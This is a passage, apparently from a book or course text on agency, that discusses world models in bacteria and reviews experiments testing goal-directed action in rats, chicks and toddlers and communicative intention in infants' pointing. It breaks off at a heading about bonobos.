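A more definite example for a realist is the bacterium's record of earlier sugar concentrations, which it needs to tell whether the concentration is rising. The bacterium stores this record as chemical changes to its receptors. In 2000 Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues showed that these changes work as integral feedback, building up for as long as the receptors' activity differs from its usual level. As a result, a bacterium in water that is uniformly richer in sugar soon tumbles as often as before. By the internal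 model principle, this mechanism contains a model, but only of a constant background.

The record may count as a representation of the recent past, but it does not let the bacterium predict where a run will take it, and none of the theorems implies that the bacterium must be able to. At each moment it only has to make itself slightly more likely to continue in a good direction. This is close to the immediate goals that Richens and colleagues found require no world model. The theorems therefore have almost no bearing on minimal agency. They count instead against the claim that a creature could succeed at a great variety of long tasks without any information about how its world works.

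### Planing the door

The claim that flexible agents need to *represent* a model goes further, and an experiment on an agent's internal states could support or refute it. Suppose researchers find a state in the robot that seems to stand for how easily the door opens, and they change it without changing the door. If all the bets shift together, and the robot also starts to choose routes through that door in pursuit of quite different goals, then the state guides its behaviour by standing for the door. Levine regards such interventions as a harder next step after recovering models from behaviour.

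Richens and colleagues warn of circularity here, arguing that if we assume an agent will respond consistently to such changes, we already assume that it has a model of causes and effects. But the experimenter can test for consistent responses without assuming them, because the robot might fail the test, as the robot with the table would.

The strongest evidence against the realist would be an agent that succeeds at a wide range of long tasks, old and new, but has no internal state that represents a feature of its environment, such as a door, across all the tasks that depend on it. Altering any part of the agent would disrupt a few tasks and leave the rest unchanged, including others that depend on the same door. We could still recover a model from the agent's choices, but flexible pursuit of goals would not require a represented one.

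It is much harder to alter a single state in an animal's brain, but an experimenter can change a single fact about its world. Suppose a rat that is neither hungry nor thirsty discovers that a passage in its maze now ends in a wall. If it later avoids the passage when seeking food and when seeking water, without first failing to reach either one that way, then it is using what it learned once for two goals. The experiment should also check that the rat enters the passage when the food is on the near side of the wall, since otherwise it might simply have come to dislike the place.

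## How goal-directed action is tested in animals and infants

Saying that a rat runs to the corner where it usually finds food because it wants food explains very little if the running is our only evidence of the wanting. Biggar (1983), in *The Cognition of Agency in the Young Child*, quotes the philosopher Charles Taylor's point that no evidence could count against such an explanation, and that we could never use it to predict what the animal will do. One solution is to change what the rat wants while it is somewhere else, for instance by making the food disgusting to it, and then to predict what it will do when it comes back.

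Without a test for goal-directed action, it is easy to find purposes everywhere. The ethologist Donald Griffin thought that caddis fly larvae might be acting intentionally when they build their cases from pieces of leaf. If you cut away the front of a finished case, the larva clips leaves into shapes it did not use the first time, and so restores the original staggered pattern. In *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language within Comparative Psychology*, Heyes (1987) complained that neither Griffin nor Dennett's instrumentalism gave scientists an adequate way to tell which behaviour they should *not* describe in terms of beliefs and wishes.

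### A belief and a desire

In 1990 Heyes and the psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for intentional action in animals. The act must result from a belief that it causes a certain outcome and a desire for that outcome, and it must be rational given that belief and desire. Davidson's causal theory relies on much the same states, but Heyes and Dickinson wanted to test experimentally whether a creature without language has them.

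Neither a desire nor a belief explains an animal's behaviour without the other. Bennett (1991) says in *How to read minds in behavior* that what an animal does shows what it wants only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. A rat that presses a lever may want food and think that pressing brings it, or it may want to avoid a shock and think that pressing prevents it. So the experimenter tries to change either the desire or the belief and leave the other alone.

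The desire criterion requires the act to depend on how much the animal currently wants the outcome. A rat that presses a lever to get sugar should press less once it no longer wants sugar. The belief criterion requires the act to depend on what the animal expects the act to cause. If sugar starts to arrive just as often when the rat does nothing, the rat should press less, and if pressing starts to prevent sugar from arriving, the rat should stop.

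Behaviour can pass the test of desire without involving any belief of this kind. *Habits in Pavlovian learning* describes experiments in which rats tasted a new flavour with sugar and came to prefer it to another flavour. The preference disappeared after the rats had drunk plenty of sugar water. The change in the sugar's value affected what they chose, although they had not learned to do anything to obtain the sugar. Dickinson and Pérez therefore add, in *Actions and Habits*, that the change in value must affect behaviour through what the animal has learned about its act and the outcome.

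The criteria lead us to expect different results from three kinds of behaviour that can look alike:

| What produces the behaviour | If the food loses its value | If the behaviour starts to prevent the food |
|---|---|---|
| A desire for food and a belief that the behaviour brings it | It decreases at once | It decreases and stays low |
| A habit that the sight of the lever sets off | It continues at first | It continues at first |
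| A learned attraction to a signal for food | It may decrease at once | It keeps coming back |

### Chasing the cup

A hungry chick running towards a food cup clearly seems to be trying to get the food. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested forty chicks, a few days old, in a straight runway with a food cup that moved when they did. For twenty of them, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as far. If a chick walked five centimetres towards the cup, the cup retreated ten and the gap grew by five. If it walked five centimetres away, the cup followed by ten and the gap shrank by five, so these chicks could get the food only by walking away from it. For the other twenty, the cup moved half as far as the chick, so they only had to walk further than usual.

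Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup on each trial. When the cup moved half as far as the chick, the chicks succeeded on 99% of trials, or 94% if everything they could see moved with the cup. When it moved twice as far as the chick, they succeeded on 35% of trials, or 22% if everything they could see moved with it. Some of the unsuccessful chicks ran after the cup so fast that they slipped and fell. When Hershberger later kept the cup still, every group reached it at least 96% of the time, so weakness or loss of interest in food did not explain the earlier failures.

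Heyes and Dickinson concluded that the chicks' approach was not intentional, because it persisted when approaching drove the food away. There is also evidence that chicks approach food without having learned that this is how to get it. Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, fed chicks by force from hatching, so they never had a chance to walk up to food and eat it. The chicks still approached a lit key and made feeding movements towards it when it signalled food, but not when it signalled sand.

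Hershberger drew a different conclusion. He was testing a theory on which the chick intends to *see* the cup loom larger, and its legs automatically do whatever normally reduces the difference between what it sees and what it intends to see. Reversing the effect of walking turns negative feedback into positive feedback, so the chick runs the wrong way. Hershberger therefore ascribed an intention to the chick and denied only that it could choose the movements to carry it out. He and Heyes and Dickinson can agree about what the chicks did but disagree about whether an animal that cannot change its means has an intention. Hurley, who held that an animal's means and ends must be able to vary independently, would presumably side with Heyes and Dickinson.

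One chick did very well, failing on only six of its last sixty trials. It stood side-on with its head up and stepped sideways until a piece of glitter tape above the cup was directly in front of it, then lowered its head and ate. Hershberger attributes this success to a fixed pattern of steps and a signal for stopping, both learned, rather than to an understanding of the problem. The pattern worked because the chick kept its eyes off the cup. When it lowered its head too early, it chased the cup away like the others, but soon gave up and went back to sidestepping.

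### Spoiling the reward

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them another kind that did not depend on pressing. They then let some of the rats eat the food they had worked for and injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, so that they came to dislike that food. The other rats got the same treatment with the free food, so every rat had been ill and had learned to avoid one of the foods. When the rats could press the lever again, those that disliked the food they had worked for pressed less than those that disliked the free food.

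The rats received no food during this test, so any difference between the groups must have come from what they had learned earlier, as *A Theory of Actions and Habits* (2019) explains. If pressing had still produced the pellets, the rats could have learned during the test that it now led to something nasty, and they would have stopped even if they had never expected anything in particular from the lever. Adams and Dickinson brought the food back only later, to check that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

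A rat that passes the test has learned that pressing the lever brings these pellets, later learned that the pellets are disgusting, and combined the two. It has never pressed the lever and got a disgusting pellet. If the sight of the lever simply triggered the pressing, the illness should have made no difference.

A sceptic might reply that the rats avoid the lever only because it reminds them of the bad pellets. Such behaviour would meet the desire criterion but not the belief criterion. In 1996 Dickinson and colleagues addressed this objection by giving rats a pole that they could push left for one food or right for another. Once one of the foods had lost its value, the rats pushed less in the direction that had produced it. The pole was the same in both cases, so the rats must have connected each food with a particular push.

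Experimenters can also let an animal eat its fill instead of making it ill, so that they can compare the same animal's behaviour under different conditions. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, for example, mice that had worked for a drink of one flavour spent 45 minutes before the test drinking either that flavour or another one. Mice without much training pressed the lever less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for than after filling up on the other.

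Rats that dislike the food after the illness usually press less but do not stop altogether. The course notes Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science present this as a puzzle. If the pressing is a habit, the illness should not have affected it, and if it is goal-directed, it is odd that the rats still press at all. According to Dickinson and Pérez, a goal-directed system and a habit system both contribute to the pressing and their effects add up, so the habit remains when the rat no longer has a reason to press. This solves the puzzle, but it also means that we cannot in general classify a particular press as simply intentional or habitual.

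### A hundred pellets or five hundred

Christopher Adams found in 1982 that the result depends on how much training the rats have had. Rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing the lever pressed less after the pellets had made them ill. Rats that had earned 500 also came to dislike the pellets and would not have eaten them, but they still pressed about as much as rats that had no aversion.

Because the two groups' pressing looked much the same before the illness, this finding suggests that an action can begin as goal-directed and become a habit without any obvious change in the movement.

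It is not clear how reliable the effect is. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes it as repeatedly replicated in both animals and humans. In rats and mice, many experiments have found something like it, but the amount of training is a poor guide on its own. Other details of the experiment matter as well:

- When the appearance of a lever signalled the start of each trial, rats became insensitive to devaluation quickly. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* describes rats that were sensitive after a single session of this kind and tested them again after six.
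- In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, rats stayed sensitive if food became available every 90 seconds on average but not if it became available every 15 seconds. The second arrangement had also given them far more food, which might explain the difference.
- Rats that worked for alcohol were still sensitive after at least 100 sessions, according to *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, although individual rats changed in different directions.
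- The same mouse can be sensitive in one thing it does and not in another. With long training, the mice in *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* went on pressing the lever for a devalued reward, but they licked less and checked less often whether it had arrived.

Too little training can also produce insensitivity. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats adjusted their pressing after 16 training sessions, but not after two or eight. So an animal may fail the test because it no longer takes account of the outcome, or because it has not yet learned what outcome its action produces.

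The evidence that longer training produces habits is much weaker in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained volunteers to press keys for two snacks, for either one day or three, and then had them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those trained for three days kept pressing. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to produce habits through longer training, including attempts to repeat this experiment. Two other teams have since failed to reproduce its result.

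These teams suggested that the task might be so good at producing habits that one day is enough. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer the simpler explanation that some people still wanted the snack. Someone who is full of crisps may press the key to get crisps for later, or because she thinks a high score will please the experimenter. Her behaviour would look habitual although she was pursuing a goal. To avoid this problem, they used money and devalued one outcome by making participants lose money instead of earning it. Among 107 students, longer training made no difference, and most adjusted their behaviour. Those who did not were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. In the earlier data too, people were more likely to keep pressing if the devaluation had not worked well on them.

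People clearly have habits, and Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think better methods can reveal them, for example by making people respond too fast to think. But their results show how easily one can mistake an agent with an unexpected goal for one with no goal.

### Can one test a single belief?

In 1995 the philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff used this kind of mistake to argue that no experiment can test a belief or a desire alone. If a rat keeps pressing for food that made it ill, we can conclude that it does not believe that pressing brings the food, or we can suppose that some other belief or desire explains the pressing. As the philosopher W. V. Quine argued about scientific hypotheses generally, we can always save a claim from an unwelcome result by revising something else.

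Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, reply that they never thought a single experiment could settle the matter, and they offer an example that supports Allen and Bekoff's point. If a researcher trains hungry rats to work for a sugar solution and then makes them thirsty instead, their behaviour changes only if they have already had a chance to consume the solution and dry food pellets while thirsty. One would expect thirst alone to make them want the solution more, since it is wet, but apparently a rat has to learn from experience how much it values the solution when thirsty. A researcher who did not know this would wrongly conclude that the rats' behaviour was not intentional.

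Heyes and Dickinson add that people can also be too reluctant to conclude that behaviour is not intentional. People are tempted to explain even the way sunflowers turn towards the light in terms of purposes. Realists about mental states have no reason to take such explanations seriously unless someone can say when they are unacceptable.

Allen and Bekoff had suggested that Hershberger's chicks might have kept believing that approach leads to food because it did on about 30% of trials. Heyes and Dickinson reply with an experiment on a pigeon. The pigeon pecked at a small visual signal that had always come before food. The experimenters then changed the setup so that pecking the signal cancelled the food. After several trials without food, the pigeon stopped pecking, so food followed the signal again. The pigeon then resumed pecking and lost the food once more. It went through this cycle twice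 in forty trials, and such cycles can often continue indefinitely.

If the pigeon had believed that pecking brought food, getting food without pecking should have weakened this belief. Instead, getting food this way restored the pecking. This argument is strong for the pigeon but applies less directly to the chicks. When only the cup moved, the chicks got better and then worse, much as Heyes and Dickinson would expect, but Hershberger explained the decline differently. The chicks had learned to walk to a piece of glitter tape that marked where they would meet the cup, and as they became more confident, they started turning towards the cup too soon.

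Allen and Bekoff also denied that beliefs and desires must show in rational action. A bee might have a map of its surroundings even if it failed these tests. Heyes and Dickinson ask how anyone could know that the map stands for something *for the bee*, and not just for the scientist studying it, unless the bee acts sensibly given what is on the map. Well-adapted behaviour is not enough, because natural selection can make behaviour look sensible in normal surroundings, whatever goes on in the individual. Researchers therefore have to test the animal in situations that its ancestors did not face.

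This is a good argument about evidence, but it does not show that states which fail to produce rational action have no content. It may be best to treat the criteria as provisional, as Allen suggests for philosophical theories of intentionality in *Intentionality: Natural and Artificial*. People studied gold by its colour and density before anyone understood atoms, and it would have been a mistake to define gold by those properties. Researchers can likewise use the criteria to sort behaviour for now and revise them if the sorting turns out badly.

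### Toddlers and boring cartoons

In 2008 Ulrike Klossek, James Russell and Dickinson gave the devaluation test to children between one and four years old. The children touched pictures on a screen, each of which played a different cartoon clip. They then watched one of the clips repeatedly until it lost its appeal. When they could touch the pictures again, but no clips played, children over about two tended to avoid the picture that had played that clip. Younger children showed no such preference.

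Ben Kenward and colleagues found something similar in 2009 by making an outcome more attractive instead of less. Children of 14, 19 and 24 months learned to press a button to get an object out of a box, and some then learned that the object was worth having. After the object had disappeared, 24-month-olds who had learned its value were more likely to press the button than others their age. The object's value made no difference at 14 and 19 months.

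Failing the devaluation test does not mean that a 19-month-old does nothing on purpose. Kenward and colleagues distinguish two senses of "goal-directed". In the first, the body organises a movement towards a target, which even newborns' bodies do. In the second, someone chooses what to do by combining what she wants with what she knows about the results of her actions. The devaluation test concerns only the second. The younger children may have failed it because they had not learned exactly what the button did, because they had not come to want the object, or because they had both the knowledge and the desire but did not combine them.

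Later evidence makes the first explanation more likely, at least for some children. In 2012 Klossek and Dickinson gave children aged one and a half to three a second training session on the touch screen and found that even the younger ones could choose rationally. More training seems to have made the children sensitive to the value of the outcome, although it had made Adams's rats insensitive to it. The children may have been like the rats that adjusted their pressing after 16 sessions but not after eight.

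Even so, what toddlers do at the screen may really differ from what infants do on the living-room floor. When a one-year-old crawls round a chair to get a ball, she has probably just seen it, and it may still be in view, so a cued representation of the ball could guide her all the way. A child who leaves the boring picture alone has to take account of a clip that is not playing, and of what it was like to watch it. So an infant may well act on purpose before she can pass the test, but she may not yet be able to choose between actions by the value of absent outcomes.

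### A kick and a mobile

Babies of two or three months can't press buttons reliably, so experimenters study their kicking instead. In a procedure that Carolyn and David Rovee introduced in 1969, a ribbon connects the baby's ankle to a mobile above her cot, so the mobile jiggles when she kicks. Within minutes, most babies kick much more often.

The psychologist John Watson studied how babies detect connections between their actions and what happens around them. In an experiment he published with Craig Ramey in 1972, eight-week-olds had a mobile at home for ten minutes a day over two weeks. For some babies, the mobile turned when they pressed their heads against a pillow, and these babies came to press more often. Pressing did not increase among babies whose mobile stayed still or turned regardless of what they did. Many of those who controlled the mobile also began to smile and coo at it.

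According to Watson, a baby could track both the probability that the mobile moves soon after she kicks and the probability that she had just kicked, given that the mobile moved. Suppose the ribbon is attached to her right ankle and she kicks ten times with each leg. The mobile moves ten times, so it follows only half her kicks, but a kick precedes every movement. Watson proposed that when the first probability is lower than the second, the baby should try a narrower range of movements. If she kicks only with her right leg, both probabilities rise to 1.

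If instead a draught also moved the mobile ten times, and she kicked ten times with her right leg, a movement would follow every kick but a kick would precede only half the movements. In this case, she should look for a wider range of things that she does which might account for the rest. (She won't find any, because the draught is not her doing, and this would itself be worth discovering.)

When a baby's limb is connected to a mobile, she comes to move that limb more, but this is weak evidence that she has learned what she can affect. In 2018 Lorijn Zaadnoordijk and colleagues simulated a baby in this experiment. The simulated baby tended to repeat movements that an interesting effect had followed, but it had no representation of the causal connection or of itself as the cause. It still came to move the connected limb more, as real babies do. Real babies may not be this simple, but we cannot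 tell from an increase in kicking whether a baby has any sense of making the mobile move.

Aliza Sloan, Nancy Jones and Scott Kelso reported experiments in 2023 that recorded the movements of three- and four-month-olds and the mobile together, before, during and after the two were connected. They argue that agency can emerge quite suddenly as the baby and the mobile become coordinated, and that stillness is as important as movement. If the baby pauses and the mobile stops too, the contrast may help her discover that she is moving it.

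These recordings contain much more information than a count of kicks, and a simulation that matched only the count might not match the pauses. But someone could build a simulated baby that also pauses, for example because it gets tired or is briefly distracted by the mobile's movement. We would then have to ask whether the real babies' pauses do anything that the simulated ones do not. In any case, Kelso explains the change by how the baby and the mobile interact, without appealing to a goal that the baby represents beforehand. If he is right, the experiment supports agency without a represented goal.

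An experimenter could try devaluation here too by letting the baby watch the same mobile move by itself, with no ribbon attached, until she is bored with it. The experimenter would then reconnect the ribbon to her ankle but keep the mobile still. If she kicked less from the outset than a baby who had grown bored with a different toy, this would suggest that she had been kicking to make that mobile move. Watching the mobile beforehand would not make the simulated baby kick less, because it only repeats movements that have had an effect.

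Biggar argued in 1983 that detecting contingencies is only part of agency. An infant must notice regular connections between what she does and what happens, and derive rules from them. She must also develop "intentional structures", which organise her actions around effects she is trying to bring about. This division resembles the later one between belief and desire, although Biggar gave communication a special role and held that children become agents largely through cooperation with other people.

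Biggar based his model on regular films of one girl with her mother, from 8 to 22 months, and then compared it with five other children, each of whom he observed for three months. The girl used her mother as a source of pleasure, to show her how to achieve some effect, or to set things up so that the girl could achieve it herself. Asking someone to set things up is a good sign of intentional structure, because it makes sense only as a step towards something else. Biggar also thought that the children varied mainly because some mothers mostly direct and control, while others mostly suggest and join in.

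Observing children at home has advantages over testing them on a touch screen, but it does not let researchers change what a child wants while keeping everything else the same. If a girl hands her mother a box to open, she may want what is inside, or handing it over may just be their routine. Observing her once after she has tired of the contents would do more to distinguish these explanations than filming her for another month while she still likes them.

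### Representing the pellet

If a rat passes the devaluation test, some state of the rat must connect pressing with this particular food, and the food's new value must be able to affect the rat through that state. The state guides the pressing by standing for the food. It can also be wrong, and it is wrong during the test itself, because the experimenters have switched off the food supply and the rats in the control group press for pellets that will not come. It is also a detached representation, since there is no food in the box to prompt it. A pass is therefore good evidence of representation in the strict sense, not just evidence that it is convenient to describe the rat in terms of beliefs and desires.

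The rat's representation of the link between pressing and food need not be a belief like a person's belief that a shop closes at six. De Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, show that associations between ideas could play the same role. Thinking of the food may bring pressing to mind, or thinking of pressing may bring to mind the food and then the rat's attitude to it. *GOALIATH* objects that the terms "belief criterion" and "desire criterion" bring in more theory than we need. That may be so, but on the associative account, too, something in the rat stands for an absent pellet. An opponent of representation would do better to argue that illness changes the rat's readiness to press without involving any such state. The results with the pole make that difficult, because the rats changed how they pushed in one direction and not the other.

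Failing the test shows much less than passing it. A rat that has already earned 500 pellets may represent food well, and refuse it when it arrives, even though the representation has no influence on its pressing. The students who misunderstood the instructions also had many representations, some of them false.

The evidence for insects is suggestive but incomplete. In 2019 Makoto Mizunami and colleagues trained crickets to associate a smell with water. After brief training, crickets that had drunk their fill responded less to the smell, but after long training, drinking their fill did not reduce their response. This closely resembles the result with Adams's rats, but the crickets did not have to act to get the water. Like the rats that lost their taste for a flavour, they satisfy at most the desire criterion. An experiment could test the belief criterion by training an insect to perform two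 actions on the same object, each for a different food, then devaluing one food and checking whether only the action that earned it declines.

A creature can fail Heyes and Dickinson's test and still be an agent. A woman who means to drive to the beach on Saturday may find herself halfway to her office. Her taking the usual turning fails the test because it did not depend on a desire to get to work, which she didn't have. But she was steering the whole time, slowing for corners and stopping at lights, and she turned round when she noticed. Taking the turning was something she did, not something that merely happened to her, and the same may be true of a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it will not eat.

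## What experiments show about communicative intention in infants and apes

An infant's pointing at a toy, like a rat's lever pressing, may have more than one explanation. Perhaps pointing has usually brought her toys, and the sight of one now sets off the gesture. Perhaps she represents the effect she wants, which is her father handing her the toy. Or perhaps she also wants him to understand what she is asking for. In *A New Look at Infant Pointing*, Tomasello, Carpenter and Liszkowski describe a debate over whether infants who point are trying to make other people know something (the "rich" reading) or only do something (the "lean" reading). They defend the rich reading, on which twelve-month-olds who point are in some sense trying to influence an adult's mind.

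The lean reading fits both a learned routine and a represented effect. In principle, two tests would separate all three possibilities:

| What lies behind the request | If the toy has lost its appeal beforehand | If the adult misunderstands but happens to hand over the right toy |
|---|---|---|
| A learned routine | She asks for it at first | She stops asking |
| A represented effect | She does not ask | She stops asking |
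| A wish to be understood | She does not ask | She corrects the adult |

The test in the last column can support the rich reading but can't refute it. A child might understand minds and still not care what her father thinks once she has the toy, just as adults sometimes let misunderstandings pass.

### Looking, waiting and trying again

Researchers usually start from outward signs that a signal is intentional. As Liszkowski (2008), in *Before L1*, recounts, Bates looked for infants who glance at the adult, persist and adapt until they reach their goal, and use a gesture whose form has become conventional. People who study apes look for much the same things, and for whether the animal waits for a response. These signs are good evidence that a creature controls its signal, unlike someone who yelps when a wasp stings her. But each has an explanation that involves no thoughts about anyone's mind:

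- A signaller may check its audience. Liszkowski reports that twelve-month-olds point less when the adult has turned sideways and can't see them. But a face turned towards the infant could play the same part as the tone did for Dretske's rat.
- It may wait for a response. People also wait after pressing the button for a lift.
- It may persist until it gets a response. This shows that something counts as success, but the success could consist in getting a biscuit. A torpedo is persistent too.
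- It may change the signal when the first one fails. This is more impressive, because Hurley's animals also had to be able to change their means. But a creature might simply work through a list, as *Stentor* may do when something irritates it.

The way an animal changes its signals can provide further evidence of communicative intention. In 2007 Erica Cartmill and Richard Byrne reported an experiment in which captive orangutans gestured for one of two foods, one much nicer than the other. When the experimenter handed over only half of the nicer food, the orangutans mostly repeated the gestures they had just used, but when she handed over the other food, they switched to new ones. The orangutans may have been able to tell being partly understood from being misunderstood, but they would have behaved the same way if they repeated whatever had partly worked and dropped whatever had failed, without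 any idea of being understood.

### Four ways to answer a point

To find out what infants want when they point, Liszkowski, Carpenter and colleagues (2004), in *Twelve-month-olds point to share attention and interest*, varied what they got. Seventy-five infants, all about a year old, sat facing a screen with curtained windows, in which puppets danced or lights flashed. The things were out of reach, so the infants were unlikely to be asking for them. Whenever an infant pointed, the adult next to her reacted for ten seconds in one of four ways, and each infant met only one of these:

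- The adult looked back and forth between the infant and the puppet and talked excitedly about the puppet.
- She looked only at the infant and talked excitedly about her.
- She looked at the puppet in silence.
- She ignored both and picked at her nails.

Infants whose adult talked about the puppet pointed on more trials than infants in any other group, but fewer times within a trial. They also held each point longer than infants whose adult looked at the puppet in silence or ignored everything. Liszkowski and colleagues conclude that the infants wanted the adult to attend to the puppet and comment on it, and that they repeated the gesture when the adult did not do both.

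The results make it unlikely that the infants were pointing only for themselves. They also count against the claim by the psychologists Chris Moore and Barbara D'Entremont that infants of this age point to draw attention to themselves. If that were right, an adult who gazed at the infant and talked about the infant's big eyes should have given the infant exactly what it wanted.

Liszkowski and colleagues also argue that learning alone cannot easily explain why infants pointed on more trials for one adult but more often within a trial for the others. This argument seems weaker. A rat whose lever has stopped delivering food will often press harder at first and then give up. Infants who had learned that pointing brings an interesting comment might similarly repeat the gesture when no comment came, and point less on later trials. The number and length of the points are also not independent evidence,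 because an infant who holds one long point has less of the ten seconds left for another.

Tomasello and colleagues describe a later experiment in which the adult responded with just as much delight, but sometimes to the wrong object. The infants then pointed again at the one they had meant, so the adult's excitement satisfied them only when it was about the right object. But an infant can see and hear which object an adult is looking at and talking about. Onishi, Krehm and Vouloumanos (2014) point out that infants might have learned that pointing brings attention or objects without understanding that it conveys information. They add that earlier experiments could not directly address this because the infants took part in the exchange themselves.

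### The missing hole punch

A better test uses an adult who has lost something, because she needs information that the infant has. In the first experiment of *12- and 18-Month-Olds Point to Provide Information for Others* (Liszkowski, Carpenter and colleagues, 2006), 53 infants watched an adult accidentally drop objects such as a pen or a toy hammer and then look around for them. The infants pointed to the object on 58% of trials, and very rarely seemed to want it for themselves. But they might have pointed because the falling object caught their attention, or because the adult soon asked where it was.

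A second experiment, with 32 infants, dealt with both possibilities. The adult used one of two objects, for instance punching holes in paper with a hole punch while a cardboard box lay beside it. Then either she knocked both objects off the table or another person moved them while she was away. When she came to punch the next sheet, she looked puzzled and began to search. Twelve-month-olds pointed to the object she needed on 24% of trials and to the other object on 9%. At eighteen months, the figures were 35% and 10%. The infants made about 80% of the points before the adult had asked anything.

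Liszkowski and colleagues take this as evidence that the infants wanted to help the adult by informing her. In *Infant Pointing* (2007), a reply to this rich reading, Southgate, van Maanen and Csibra suggest that the infants may have wanted to see her use the hole punch again. Liszkowski and colleagues had thought such actions too dull for infants to want repeated, but Southgate and colleagues answer that infants may be keen to see strange actions whose point they don't understand. The design can't rule this out, because once the adult had found the object, she always went back to using it for about eight seconds. An infant who wanted to see the action again therefore got what it wanted as reliably as one who wanted to help. A different version could have the adult find the hole punch and put it away in her bag. An infant who wanted only to help her find it should be content with that.

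It is also unclear why infants don't inform people more often. Southgate and colleagues mention a well-known experiment by Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon, in which infants seemed to recognise that someone had a false belief about where an object was but hardly ever pointed to correct her. That person had not engaged with them beforehand, whereas the adult with the hole punch had. If infants simply had an urge to help people who lack information, this earlier engagement shouldn't matter so much.

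The best evidence that infants take account of an adult's ignorance comes from a follow-up experiment. The adult had put one object aside herself, and another had fallen away without her noticing. The infants pointed more often to the one that had fallen. By then nothing in the adult's face showed which of the two moves she had seen, so the infants must have kept some record of it. Brinck's account of visible attention doesn't cover such a record. The infants may have registered that the adult didn't know where the object was, or only that she wasn't looking when it fell, and either would be enough to choose the right object.

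### Pointing as a question

Southgate and colleagues extend their suggestion to pointing at puppets: the infant is asking for information, such as what the puppet is called or whether it is nice. This would explain why she wants an adult to look at the puppet and then respond to her. They predict that infants would not be satisfied by an adult who smiled and looked back and forth without saying anything. They also predict that infants would rarely point things out to other infants, who make poor informants. Southgate and colleagues knew of no documented case of an infant doing so.

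*Pointing as Epistemic Request* (Kovács, Tauzin and colleagues, 2014) compared how often infants pointed when an adult merely shared their interest and when the adult also gave them information. In the first experiment, 32 twelve-month-olds pointed at puppets. For half of them, the adult looked back and forth, smiled and made a noise like "uh-huh". For the others, she reacted to the puppet with surprise, delight, disgust or fright. The infants pointed on 64% of trials in the first group and 83% in the second.

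The second group had heard more varied responses, which may have been more fun. A further experiment therefore used slightly odd versions of familiar things, such as a cat in boots. The adult named each one twice, either with a word that infants of this age usually know, such as "kitty", or with an invented word. Infants who heard familiar words pointed on 67% of trials, and those who heard invented words pointed on 86%. In both experiments the two groups pointed about equally often at first and differed later, so the adult's responses seem to have caused the difference.

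*Infant pointing serves an interrogative function* (Lucca and Wilbourn, 2019) cites this work and Begus and Southgate (2012) as evidence that infants point to request information, much as older children ask questions. The work is good evidence that new information encourages pointing. But infants who got only "uh-huh" still pointed on almost two thirds of trials, so they may also like sharing their interest. Infants may also point more for an unfamiliar word simply because it is a more interesting noise. An experiment could test this by having a loudspeaker produce the new word whenever an infant points. If infants pointed just as much for the loudspeaker, their pointing need not be a request to the adult.

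The proposal is mainly about the infant's motive, so it does not decide between the rich and lean readings. An infant who asks a question might want her father to realise that she is asking, or she might want only the words that usually follow. Southgate and colleagues agree that infants may take account of what adults know, but they deny that there is convincing evidence that infants of about one year intend to have their intentions recognised, as in Grice's second clause. Helping an adult find a hole punch is not such evidence, because the adult will find it whether or not she realises that the infant meant to show her. Tomasello and colleagues are also unsure whether one-year-olds have this intention, though they think infants may have a simple, undivided form of it.

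### The right toy for the wrong reason

Children who get the toy they asked for have usually also been understood. Shwe and Markman (1997), in *Young Children's Appreciation of the Mental Impact of Their Communicative Signals*, separated the two. Thirty-month-olds asked an experimenter for something in four conditions, which varied whether she understood the request and whether they got what they wanted. The children clarified their requests more when she had misunderstood, even if they had got what they wanted. In 2010 Gerlind Grosse, Tanya Behne, Carpenter and Tomasello adapted the method for younger children, and found that even eighteen-month-olds tended to correct an adult who had handed over the right object by luck.

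A child who represents only the effect she wants has no reason to say anything more once she is holding the toy. If she wants to correct what the adult thinks she asked for, she must represent the adult's thought and what it is about, which is metarepresentation even by Sperber's standard. Her aim also comes close to Grice's second clause, since she wants the adult to recognise what she wanted.

Habit may be a simpler explanation of the correction. Two-year-olds spend a lot of time naming things with adults, so they may supply the right name whenever they hear the wrong one. To test this, the adult could use the wrong name for a toy that the child has not asked for. If children corrected her just as often, the original result would show little about communication. If they corrected her mainly when she had misunderstood their request, that pattern would be hard to explain without supposing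 that they wanted to be understood.

Another way to find Grice's second intention is to look for children who hide it, as an adult might by leaving an empty cup near the coffee machine to avoid seeming to ask for more. The adult has to distinguish what he wants others to see from what he wants them to know about his intention. Tomasello and colleagues say that one- and two-year-olds don't seem to hide their intentions in this way. In 2013 Grosse, Thom Scott-Phillips and Tomasello told children that an adult was looking for a toy but wanted to find it by herself. Three-year-olds often made the toy easier to see and tried to conceal that they had done so. This is much better evidence for separate intentions than any pointing, but these children were about two years older than infants who are just beginning to point.

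Younger children do better as recipients. Tomasello and colleagues describe an experiment by Behne and colleagues in which fourteen-month-olds found a hidden toy when an adult pointed to the right bucket, but not when her finger was aimed at the same bucket while she absent-mindedly examined her wrist. Csibra would say that the children could tell whether a gesture was meant for them. But using such a gesture does not require producing one with Grice's intentions. Great apes typically look where a human points but still fail to find the food.

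### Bonobos who have seen the grape

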